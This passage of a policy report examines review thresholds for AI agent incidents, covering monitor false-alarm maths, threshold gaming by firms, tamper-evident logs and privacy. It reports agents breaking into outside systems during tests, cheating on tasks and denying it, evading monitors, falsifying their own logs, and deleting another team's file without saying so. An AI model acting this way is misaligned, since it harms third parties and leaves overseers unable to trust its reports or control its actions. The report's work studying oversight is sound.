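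A regulator would have to work with entries like the OECD's on the break-ins by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul*. It has a short AI-generated summary and lists economic, property and reputational harm, but it gives no severity level or number of runs and includes no logs. A news-based collection could not have included the break-ins before Anthropic disclosed them, because the victims Anthropic was able to contact had noticed nothing.

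### What Anthropic's searches counted

Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents in six runs. After a fourth incident came to light, Anthropic widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, in seven runs, and nothing else of similar or worse severity.

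Each of these totals gives a different rate.

| What the rate is divided by | Total | Runs in serious incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs in the first search | 141,006 | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Transcripts with signs of internet access | 9.2 million | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The highest rate is about 3,000 times the lowest. The last two rates are also rough because the wider search included logs from sub-agents, so one run may have produced several transcripts.

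None of the three figures is a rate for ordinary use. All seven runs were hacking tests without the usual safeguards, and the instructions did not say which systems were off limits. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack. Most of the 481 million transcripts also came from tests and training, where agents may have had no outside system to damage. Customers, by contrast, give agents real passwords and databases, as PocketOS did.

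The rate can also change with each new model. In a simulated copy of Mythos 5's test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time.

Lowering the threshold adds cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four milder kinds of behaviour on real websites:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
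- submitting a sensitive form without good reason;
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to avoid the limits on a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. Some involved US government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. A trigger based on harm would probably exclude all of the cases. A trigger based on conduct, requiring review when an agent enters a system outside its task, would probably include the first case and perhaps the third, but probably not the use of link shorteners.

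Searches like this also take a lot of resources. If people had spent 15 minutes on each of the 9.2 million flagged transcripts, it would have taken 2.3 million hours, or more than 1,200 years for one full-time employee. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, almost no other developer could run a search on this scale.

### Rates from tests

Independent tests offer a fairer comparison between companies. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in early December 2026, and it includes a measure of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the measure uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another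 team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest rate and nearly 80 times Astra's. The number of reviews under any trigger based on conduct would therefore depend heavily on which models people use.

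A regulator who applied these percentages to everyday work would greatly overestimate the number of reviews. Gray Swan weights its 25 scenarios equally, but customers may rarely give agents tasks with such tempting shortcuts. Much of the cheating would also be too trivial to review.

Hacking tests also produce high rates. In an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, agents took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions the institute catalogued, so this rate depends on which models are tested.

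The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely reviewers inspect the logs. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) individually examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successes under normal instructions. The models and conditions differed, so closer inspection may not explain the whole gap. Asking the agents would not settle how often they cheat. When the UK institute tested five leading models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

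### Rates from real work

Records of real work are better evidence for a regulator, though few companies publish them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge about 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public dataset and the rest from Transluce, the research group where Zhang works. The behaviours it covered included "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, for example by merging its own code without approval. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences, such as damage that was hard to reverse.

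Severe monitor evasion appeared in 1.9% of the public sessions, or about 95 of 4,990. At Transluce, it appeared in at most one of 3,671 sessions (0.0%). For overselling, in which an agent makes misleading claims about its work, the severe rates were 1.8% in the public sessions and 0.1% at Transluce. The two groups of users probably had different models, tasks and habits, and a regulator who measured only one group would badly misjudge the rates in the other.

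OpenAI has monitored tens of millions of coding runs by its own staff over five months. According to IT Brief UK, no real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for problems such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts. If "tens of millions" means between 20 and 90 million, that is one per 20,000 to 90,000 runs. Many of the alerts came from employees deliberately testing the system, so the rate for ordinary work was lower.

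Anthropic's monitoring of its Mythos Preview model found smaller figures, but they are rates per completion. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's findings, reports that the model got around restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions and transferred data without authorisation in less than 0.0002%. Comparing these rates with OpenAI's figures would require the number of completions in a typical run.

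### Rare events and false alarms

Published rates range from a few percent of sessions to less than one in 500,000 completions. One reviewable event per 100,000 runs, a round figure close to the lower end of OpenAI's alert rate, can illustrate what happens when a company looks for rare events with an imperfect monitor.

Suppose agents complete 10 million runs a day, with 100 reviewable events among them. A monitor flags 99% of these events and 0.1% of harmless runs.

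1. The monitor flags 99 of the 100 real events.
2. It also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900 runs, which is about 10,000 false alarms.
3. Reviewers receive about 10,100 flags, of which 99 are real, so the monitor's precision is 99 ÷ 10,100, or about 1%.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *d* is the share of real events that the monitor detects and *f* is the share of harmless runs that it flags by mistake, then:

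precision = *db* ÷ (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The next table changes one input at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Real events flagged per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| Base rate rises to 1 in 10,000 | 990 | 9,999 | 9.0% |
| Base rate falls to 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Detection falls to 62% | 62 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
| False alarms fall to 0.01% | 99 | 1,000 | 9.0% |
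| False alarms fall to 0.001% | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| Only 1 million runs a day | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |

The reviewers' workload depends most on the false-alarm rate. For half the flags to be real, that rate has to fall to roughly the base rate, which here means one false alarm per 100,000 harmless runs. Reducing the number of runs would reduce the number of flags, but not the share that are wrong.

Better detection barely changes the workload, but it lets fewer real events escape review. The 62% in the table comes from the study of AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors reported the other 61.7%. The true detection rate may have been higher, because monitors might have later caught some of the incidents that people reported first. It may also have been lower, because the study could not count incidents that both people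 and monitors missed. At 62%, 38 of the 100 daily events would go unflagged and could be found only through complaints or random checks.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* offers some evidence for a more hopeful figure. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. No agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence in these cases, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught them all. But the list includes only cases that people found, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse ones. METR collected most of the 44 cases for a review in early 2026, before the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified parts of their own records.

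METR's severity scale could be useful for setting thresholds because it grades incidents by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. Its four tiers range from agents that stayed within the bounds of their task to agents that resisted an active investigation or an attempt to shut them down. A regulator could apply such a scale to a near miss without estimating the damage it might have caused.

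A second check can remove most false alarms. Suppose another monitor reads the 10,100 flagged runs, recognises 95% of the real events and wrongly passes on 1% of the false alarms. Reviewers would then receive about 94 real events and 100 false ones a day, raising precision from 1% to about 48%. This assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If both read an agent's reasoning text and accept its claim that a target is simulated, as Anthropic's monitor did with Mythos 5, the second check will miss more real events than calculated.

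### What investigators can handle

Without a second check, 10,100 flags a day would overwhelm any existing agency. NHTSA expects an analyst to spend about 15 minutes on a simple crash report. At that pace, reviewing the flags would take about 2,500 hours a day, or about 316 people each working eight hours a day, seven days a week.

Even with no false alarms, there would still be 100 real events a day, or 36,500 a year. That is 14 times the NTSB's average of roughly 2,600 aviation accidents a year, and about seven times the 5,290 crashes that federal research teams investigated in 2024. The English mental health trust that replaced its severity threshold completed seven in-depth investigations in a year. If each agent event took one investigator a week, reviewing them all would require more than 800 full-time investigators, and many NTSB cases take far longer than a week.

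A regulator could also start with review capacity and use it to set the threshold. If agents complete 10 million runs a day, they complete 3.65 billion a year. An agency that could review 2,600 cases a year would need a trigger that fired about once in 1.4 million runs. If use grew tenfold, the agency would need ten times the capacity or a trigger that fired one-tenth as often per run.

The figure of ten million runs a day may already be too low. If OpenAI's staff completed 20 million runs in five months, they alone accounted for at least 130,000 a day.

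### Estimates for different thresholds

To compare thresholds, a regulator needs to know how often events happen and how severe they are. One rough guide is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, which collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. A language model rated 40.7% of the reports as negligible, 38.1% as minor (a recoverable loss), 17.1% as significant (a real cost to recover) and 3.4% as severe (irreversible or critical harm), and left the rest unrated.

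The table applies this mix to 36,500 events a year. The conduct row combines reports of destructive actions, unauthorised access and misuse of credentials. It gives a range because one report can belong to several categories.

| Threshold | Share of reports | Events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm only | 3.4% | About 1,200 |
| Significant or severe harm | 20.5% | About 7,500 |
| Any loss, even a recoverable one | 58.6% | About 21,400 |
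| Dangerous conduct, with or without harm | 17.2–25.2% | 6,300–9,200 |
| Every event | 100% | 36,500 |

Only the first row fits within the NTSB's usual number of cases. California's definition would produce far fewer, since none of this year's best-known agent incidents clearly met it. A proxy such as restoring a backup would trigger fewer reviews than the third row suggests, because many losses involve no backup, but companies' ordinary restores would add false alarms. Under wide reporting, all 36,500 events could reach the authority. Investigators with the NTSB's capacity would then review about one in 14, a much larger share than the one in 540 eligible crashes that the federal research teams study.

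The mix probably includes too many severe incidents, because people post about a lost database more readily than about a harmless slip, and they cannot post about events they never noticed. In the hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of incidents caused major harm. If the same share applied here, the first row would fall below 365 events a year. Companies also have reasons to keep their worst incidents private, which would lower the estimate.

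Separate thresholds would require many more holds than any other rule with the same upper threshold, but the same number of investigations. With the invented costs from the earlier example, a hold is worthwhile when the chance of a serious event exceeds 1 in 1,600, and an investigation when it exceeds 20%. If every reviewable event is serious, a flag with 1% precision justifies a hold but not an investigation. The second check raises precision to 48%, which would justify an investigation too, though the agency might not have anyone free to carry it out.

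If each of the 10,100 daily flags led to a 90-day hold, about 909,000 holds would be in force at any time. Even if each hold covered 100 logs of a million words each, storage would cost all the companies combined less than €1 million a year. Companies would still have to automate nearly all of the holds to limit the staff time required.

Grouping events by cause could reduce the number of investigations without raising the threshold. If a typical fault produced 20 events, the 36,500 events would have about 1,800 causes. An agency the size of the NTSB could plausibly investigate that many once analysts had worked out which events shared a cause.

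## How thresholds are gamed, and what limits it

All of these estimates assume that companies report what they find. A company that wants to avoid a review can keep an event just below the threshold, split it into smaller ones, describe it as something else, report it late or never look for it. It can also report so many events that the serious ones are hard to find. Rules on AI incidents are too new to show how often companies do any of this, so the best evidence comes from banks, railroads and makers of automated vehicles.

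### Cash deposits just under $10,000

Since 1972, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. Money launderers usually "smurf", splitting a large deposit into smaller ones that each stay below the threshold, as Takáts explains in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006). Someone with $27,000 might make three deposits of $9,000.

In 1987 the Treasury began requiring banks to add up each customer's cash transactions over a day, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress. Splitting deposits to avoid a report became a crime that year. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers anyone who causes a bank to fail to file a report "for the purpose of evading" the requirement. Since 1994 prosecutors have had to prove only that purpose, not that the defendant acted willfully, according to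 the Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 2033 Structuring*. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

In 1996 the government added the suspicious activity report, which depends on the bank's judgment. Several deposits just under $10,000 can be grounds for one. Takáts writes that the government left "suspicious" vague so that launderers could not plan around a simple rule.

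It is hard to say how much deposit splitting these measures have prevented, because a deposit that stays under the reporting threshold produces no automatic report, so nobody can count the ones that got through.

### Banks that report too much

Banks and other financial firms filed about 167 million cash reports in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through the government's main search portal. GAO calculates that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have been about $72,880 in 2023 and would have removed at least 90% of the reports. The threshold was still $10,000 in July 2026, when lawmakers of both parties pressed the Treasury to raise it, according to *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026).

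Those banks were only obeying a rule that had become stricter as prices rose. Takáts examines banks that choose to over-report. A bank is fined if it fails to report a transfer that later proves to be money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent one. If the fine is high enough, the safest course is to report everything.

In the model, a share α of transfers is money laundering. The bank sees a signal that is right with probability δ. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a transfer is money laundering is:

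- αδ ÷ (1 − α − δ + 2αδ) if the bank sees a warning sign;
- α(1 − δ) ÷ (α + δ − 2αδ) if it does not.

Suppose 1% of transfers are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time. A report costs the bank $50, and the authorities uncover 10% of laundering. The bank will report a transfer when the expected fine for staying silent is more than $50.

| | Warning sign | No warning sign |
|---|---|---|
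| Chance of money laundering | 8.3% | 0.11% |
| Fine above which the bank reports | $6,000 | $446,000 |

With a fine between those two figures, the bank reports only transfers with a warning sign, and about one report in 12 is right. Above $446,000 it reports every transfer. Each report then has a 1% chance of being right, the same as a transfer picked at random, so the reports tell the authorities nothing. (The example keeps the authorities' success rate fixed. In the full model they choose how hard to investigate after seeing whether the bank has reported.)

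Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. Takáts also finds that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because the authorities will then investigate harder, and a smaller fine will make a bank report if it is more likely to be caught. If the authorities uncovered 20% of laundering in the example, a fine of $223,000 would be enough to make the bank report everything.

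The evidence for the model is mixed. In the decade before the paper, US fines and reports rose while prosecutions for money laundering fell, which fits the theory but could have other causes. A study of Italian banks is more encouraging. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compares the change in reporting at inspected banks with the change at other banks over the same period (a difference-in-differences analysis). Banks filed more reports after an inspection, especially if the authorities then took action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. But the study concerns inspections, and very large fines could still have the effect Takáts predicts.

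Two of the model's assumptions may not hold for AI agents. Takáts assumes that a bank can say little in a short report, and that nobody can later reconstruct what the bank knew when it decided whether to report. A company can say much more by attaching part of an activity log. If it has preserved the rest, an authority can check whether staying silent was reasonable, so it need not fine the company for every unreported event that turned out badly.

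### Railroad damage near the reporting threshold

US railroads must report any train accident whose damage exceeds a set threshold. The threshold was $5,200 in 1987 and is $12,600 in 2026, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Monetary Threshold Notice*. Because damage has to be estimated, a railroad could avoid a report by estimating low.

GAO's *FRA Needs to Correct Deficiencies in Reporting Injuries and Accidents* (1989) compared five railroads' reports for 1987 with the companies' own repair and injury records. It examined a selection of accidents the railroads had left out and, separately, the damage figures for 171 accidents they had reported.

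| Railroad | Unreported accidents checked | Should have been reported | Actual damage above the reported figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSX | 21 | 9 | 69% |
| Union Pacific | 480 | 40 | 56% |
| Amtrak | 11 | 3 | 49% |
| Chicago and North Western | 20 | 0 | 4% |
| Chicago, Central and Pacific | None, for lack of records | Unknown | Unknown |

In the two Union Pacific divisions that the auditors examined, 40 of 91 reportable accidents were missing from the federal data.

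GAO blamed weak procedures and did not find that anyone had skewed an estimate on purpose. Three of the railroads relied on figures that staff had prepared at the scene, although better ones from the repair shops were generally available within a day or two. Chicago and North Western waited for the shops' figures and then reported six accidents that had at first looked too small to report.

A better test for gaming would be to count accidents in narrow bands on either side of the threshold. Carelessness would be a poor explanation for many estimates just under $5,200 and very few just above it. The audit's totals cannot show whether the errors were deliberate, but nearly all the large ones favoured the railroad, and a company has little reason to correct an error that lets it avoid filing a report.

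The audit also shows how classification can hide an event. Railroads did not have to report injuries that needed only first aid, but 61 of 521 unreported injuries had needed more than first aid. CSX and Union Pacific had missed such cases because their safety offices did not routinely check the claims files, where employees seeking compensation had described their treatment.

Early estimates of harm were poor even at the most careful railroad. Chicago and North Western reported that 37 injured employees would miss 721 workdays, but they missed 2,323. The railroad had updated its figures before filing but still had to guess how long people would take to recover. An AI company estimating its customers' losses within a few days could be wrong by as much without being dishonest.

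### Late and incomplete crash reports

The evidence of deliberate concealment is stronger in the case of Cruise, a robotaxi company whose report on an October 2023 crash left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. Under a consent order in September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. That November, it admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

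In August 2025 NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding that the company had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The delays alone do not show a motive, and an outsider could not easily tell whether they were deliberate.

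### The same tactics with AI agents

Many customers have good reasons to want a zero-retention contract, under which the AI developer keeps no logs, so having one doesn't prove bad faith. But it may hinder a review in the same way as the poor records at the Chicago, Central and Pacific, which had 361 unreported accidents and too few records for auditors to check any of them. Separate thresholds are the most vulnerable of the five positions to this problem, because their main advantage is that they preserve logs early, and here the developer has no logs to preserve. A law could reduce the temptation to avoid keeping records by presuming that an event was reportable if the company had arranged to keep no record of it anywhere.

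Companies could also avoid review by reclassifying a deployment as a test. California's clause on deceptive models already excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception, and a broader exemption would encourage companies to describe a trial with real customers as an evaluation. Triggers based on an agent's conduct are the most vulnerable, because whether an agent exceeded its task depends on how the company described the task. The label would matter less if the rule were based on whether the agent could reach real accounts or other people's systems, which can happen even in a test, as it did with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

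Companies already divide work among sub-agents for speed, and this can keep each sub-agent's harm below a threshold without anyone intending it. Suppose the German broker's agent had started 12 sub-agents, each of which deleted 10,000 client records. Each would have affected 2% of the broker's clients, well under DORA's 10% threshold, though together they would have affected 24%. A proven-harm trigger with a fixed figure is the most vulnerable to this kind of splitting unless, like DORA, it adds related events together.

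Conduct triggers have a similar problem. If one sub-agent finds a password in a file and passes it to another, the second agent's log may show only that it used a password its supervisor supplied. An authority could judge the task as a whole, starting from the person's original request, if it had the sub-agents' messages and intermediate states, which Pustozerova and colleagues want included in reports.

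Most of the candidate proxy triggers are things people do to limit damage, so tying a review to them creates an incentive not to do them. If restoring a backup or cancelling a password leads to a review, a company might rebuild the data by hand or leave the password active, just as a driver could avoid the tow-away rule by driving a damaged car home. The company could also record the restore as a routine backup test, which the sample ladder exempts.

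| Tactic | What it might look like with agents | Most exposed position |
|---|---|---|
| Staying just below | Using the lowest plausible estimate of a loss | Proven harm |
| Splitting | Counting each sub-agent's deletions separately | Proven harm |
| Reclassifying an activity | Calling a deployment a test | Dangerous conduct |
| Reclassifying a repair | Calling a restore a backup test | Observable proxy |
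| Reporting late | Delaying the moment at which the company officially "detects" an event | Separate thresholds, since logs may expire first |
| Not looking | Leaving alerts unread | Dangerous conduct |
| Keeping nothing | Choosing a zero-retention contract | Separate thresholds |
| Reporting everything | Sending every alert to the authority | Wide reporting |

These judgments follow from how the rules work. Nobody has yet measured how companies respond to any of them.

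### Logs that reveal tampering

Most of these tactics leave the log intact and affect what the company does with it, but someone could also change the log itself. The standard way to make such changes visible is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data, and altering even one character of the data produces a different fingerprint.

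| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The broker asks the agent to tidy the client database | None | 4F2A |
| 2 | The agent deletes 120,000 client records | 4F2A | 91BC |
| 3 | The agent tells the broker that the job is done | 91BC | C07E |

Suppose someone changes 120,000 to 120 in entry 2. The entry's fingerprint becomes, say, 3D55, but entry 3 still contains the old fingerprint, 91BC, and the mismatch reveals the change. The forger could update entry 3 to match, but that would change entry 3's fingerprint too.

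No later entry contains the fingerprint of entry 3, so someone could edit or delete that entry without causing a mismatch. Someone who controls the whole log could also rebuild the chain from entry 2 onward. An outsider could expose either change by comparing the log with an earlier copy of C07E.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a system for agents that closes both gaps. It records what the agent proposed to do, which safety rules applied, whether a person approved, what ran and what changed. It chains the entries, gives each batch of 100 a combined fingerprint and publishes that fingerprint on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can easily rewrite. The log's contents stay private.

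They tested it by tampering with a log of 10,000 artificial entries at ten positions, including the last two. A "fork" here means keeping two versions of the log and showing each to different people.

| Kind of tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain and batches | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Changing the order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
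| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 10% the chain missed was the final entry. The system raised no false alarms and added about 48 microseconds per entry. Publishing the fingerprints for 100,000 entries would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network, compared with $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

The structured format also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for the safety check on a destructive command returned 79 matches, only one of which was correct. A search of the structured fields returned only that one.

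The limits of the system matter a good deal for forensic review:

- It protects only what it records. If an agent acts through a route that bypasses the recorder, the log will look complete.
- Once an attacker controls the computer, the attacker can write new entries that are false, and the system will faithfully protect them.
- A published fingerprint shows that a record existed but cannot restore it if the company loses the contents.
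- The company can delay publishing, which leaves more time to alter recent entries unless someone is watching for gaps.
- The recorder leaves out the agent's reasoning text on purpose, partly because it may contain trade secrets. The Hugging Face investigators needed such text to work out the agents' motive.

Bindschaedler and colleagues ran the tampering tests once, on artificial data. They used real agent records only to test the system's speed, and those records held 38 entries from five coding tasks. They compared the system with a plain text log, not a mature commercial alternative.

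A regulator may not need the blockchain. Its main advantage is that two companies in a dispute do not have to agree beforehand on someone to trust. If the law named an authority to receive the fingerprints, ordinary timestamps or a shared public log might do the same job more cheaply. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept this option for parties that have agreed on an intermediary.

Agents as well as people may write false entries. Wijk and colleagues evaluated agent transcripts and found that agents had made small falsifications in roughly 7% of them. A recorder therefore has to run somewhere the agent cannot reach, and it should take its entries from the tools that carried out the commands.

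### Incidents that outsiders provoke

People outside the company can exploit a threshold too. An attacker could provoke an incident to expose a company's secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn of leaks from the reports and attacks on the reporting system. A rival could send many plausible complaints to make a company place holds on its logs and to keep investigators busy.

Triggers that are easy to observe are probably the easiest to provoke, since an outside service can block an agent for any reason. The harm would be limited if a complaint led only to a hold and the authority kept technical details out of published reports. It could also record who complained, so that it would notice when one source made many unsubstantiated complaints.

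### What limits gaming

The most promising remedy is to check reports against records kept by someone with no interest in avoiding a report. At the railroads, the repair shops and claims offices already had most of the missing information, but the safety offices had not asked for it. When CSX began automatically checking its injury claims against its safety records every week, it reported 5% to 10% more injuries than it would have under the old procedure, according to company officials. For agents, a similar check would compare a company's reports with records from its bank, its backup host and the services its agents log in to. It would miss any event that never left the company's own systems.

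The railroads' regulator later made two changes that would also work for AI companies. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Railroad Accident Reporting* (1996) required railroads to adopt internal procedures for accurate reporting, much as GAO had recommended. It also required them to keep records of some accidents and injuries that they did not have to report, so that inspectors could check whether a company was gaming the threshold by classifying reportable cases as unreportable.

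Audits work best when they review the events that companies decided not to report. GAO found its 52 missing accidents by reviewing events that railroads had left out of their reports. Federal inspectors had mostly looked for individual errors and generally missed the faulty procedures that caused them. Random samples of agent runs would cover events that the company never noticed. The Italian study is the best evidence that inspections change behaviour, and its results suggest that inspectors should follow up on what they find.

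The natural answer to splitting is to add related events together, but banks have found this difficult. Some told GAO that the rules on combining transactions were unclear, and some police agencies said that large combined reports about unrelated people were no use to them. A rule for agents could combine only events that came from the same request, faulty instruction or stolen credential. It should do so whatever the company intended, because sub-agents divide work for ordinary reasons. Deliberate splitting could remain an offence, as a backstop for cases where emails or other evidence show a plan.

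Penalties are the hardest remedy to set. Cruise's $1.5 million penalty was small for a company in which its parent, General Motors, had invested billions, but in Takáts's model, very large fines can overwhelm an authority with useless reports. It would make sense to vary the penalty with the conduct: little or nothing for a reasonable judgment that proved wrong, more for a late report, and most for a false report or for destroying logs. A company could then protect itself by sending a short notice on time and correcting it later, without guessing how serious the event would turn out to be.

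Companies that report honestly also need some protection, or those that search hardest for problems will be penalised most. US aviation has long offered such protection. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA, though not for crimes or accidents. An AI law could likewise promise not to penalise a company for an event that it found and reported promptly. Victims should still be free to sue, since otherwise a company could avoid paying for the damage by reporting it first. Employees who report what their company has left out would also need protection, because they may be the only people who know that an alert went unread.

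## What keeping agent logs costs in privacy

Most remedies for gaming involve keeping more logs or letting more people read them. Both can reduce other people's privacy, because an agent's log can contain a good deal about their private lives.

### What a log reveals

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a family holiday. The agent searches the user's inbox for dates and opens a message in which the user's sister mentions a hospital appointment. It reads a scan of a passport, logs in to an airline's website with a saved password and compares hotels on a dozen other sites. A complete log contains all of this, including health information about the sister, who has never used the agent.

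Logs detailed enough for forensic work reveal the most private information. Ezell and colleagues note that the log of an agent operating a browser consists of snapshots of what the agent saw. Pustozerova and colleagues want investigators to be able to trace authentication tokens, but a log that stored the tokens themselves would be worth stealing just for them. Storing a fingerprint of each token would usually be enough to show which one the agent had used.

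Removing names from logs does not fully protect the people in them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people, with a number in place of each name. Within days, New York Times reporters had identified a woman in Georgia from her searches for local services and for people with her surname. An agent's log contains more clues, such as file names, delivery addresses and an employer's internal web addresses. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can recover sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated company data.

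### The case for deleting logs

Two principles in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) favour deleting logs. Data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Storage limitation allows keeping that data in identifiable form only for as long as the purpose requires. A company that keeps every log in case an agent goes wrong has a purpose, but if one run in 100,000 leads to a reviewable event, the other 99,999 logs are mostly private material that nobody will use.

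A duty to keep all agent logs would resemble a directive that the EU's Court of Justice struck down in 2014. The directive made telephone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The court objected, among other things, that it covered people with not even a remote link to serious crime. Agent logs contain the content of communications, which those records did not, so a duty to keep all of them would probably need tighter limits. The AI Act's six-month minimum is narrower because it applies only to high-risk systems.

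A large archive of agent logs is also a target for thieves, and it could hold far more sensitive material than the access tokens exposed at Moltbook. Even if nobody steals it, a court can order the company to hand it over.

People may also change what they do if they know someone may read their logs. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about US government surveillance. Logs held by a company might deter people less, but a user might still reasonably keep an agent away from medical letters or messages to a lawyer if a regulator could later read them.

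Zero data retention addresses these concerns most fully. Even if it can also be used to avoid reviews, it leaves the developer with no data to lose in a breach or hand over to a court. The customer, such as a hospital or law firm, can still keep its own log.

### The case for keeping them

Deleting logs can also harm people. Suppose a thief uses the German broker's leaked administrator password to empty a client's account four months later. If the broker kept its logs for only 30 days, it can confirm that the money is gone but not how the thief got in. The client cannot show that the broker was careless, and the broker may suspect an innocent employee who knew the same password and whom the logs could have cleared.

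The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply when a law requires the company to keep the data or when someone needs it for a legal claim. Article 18 also lets people ask a company to keep personal data about them that it no longer needs, if they need it for such a claim. The company may then do little with the data except store it. This is close to a preservation hold started by the victim, but the victim has to ask before the company deletes the log.

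EU privacy law therefore does little to stop companies from keeping logs after a known event. It is harder to say how much they should keep before anyone knows something has gone wrong. Pustozerova and colleagues write that researchers have not yet studied the trade-off between forensic value and data minimisation in depth. Nobody can say, for example, how many more investigations would succeed with another month of logs.

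### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

The best-known dispute over keeping AI logs arose in copyright lawsuits. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and other news organisations brought similar cases. They wanted to know how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles, but OpenAI was deleting some conversations, including those users had asked it to delete.

In January 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, refused to make OpenAI keep everything. She asked whether the company could instead set aside or anonymise the chats users had deleted. By May, OpenAI had not said whether it would do so without a court order. On 13 May she ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025). The order had no end date and applied even if a user or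 a privacy law required the deletion.

OpenAI's chief operating officer explained who was affected in a public statement (Lightcap, 2025, *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands*).

| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| Business customers using the API without zero data retention | API customers with zero data retention, since OpenAI stored nothing |

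OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It also argued that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users in its objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (OpenAI, 2025). Wang had already refused to reconsider or narrow the order, according to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*. The district judge, Sidney Stein, rejected the objection. He suggested that OpenAI's user agreement already allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

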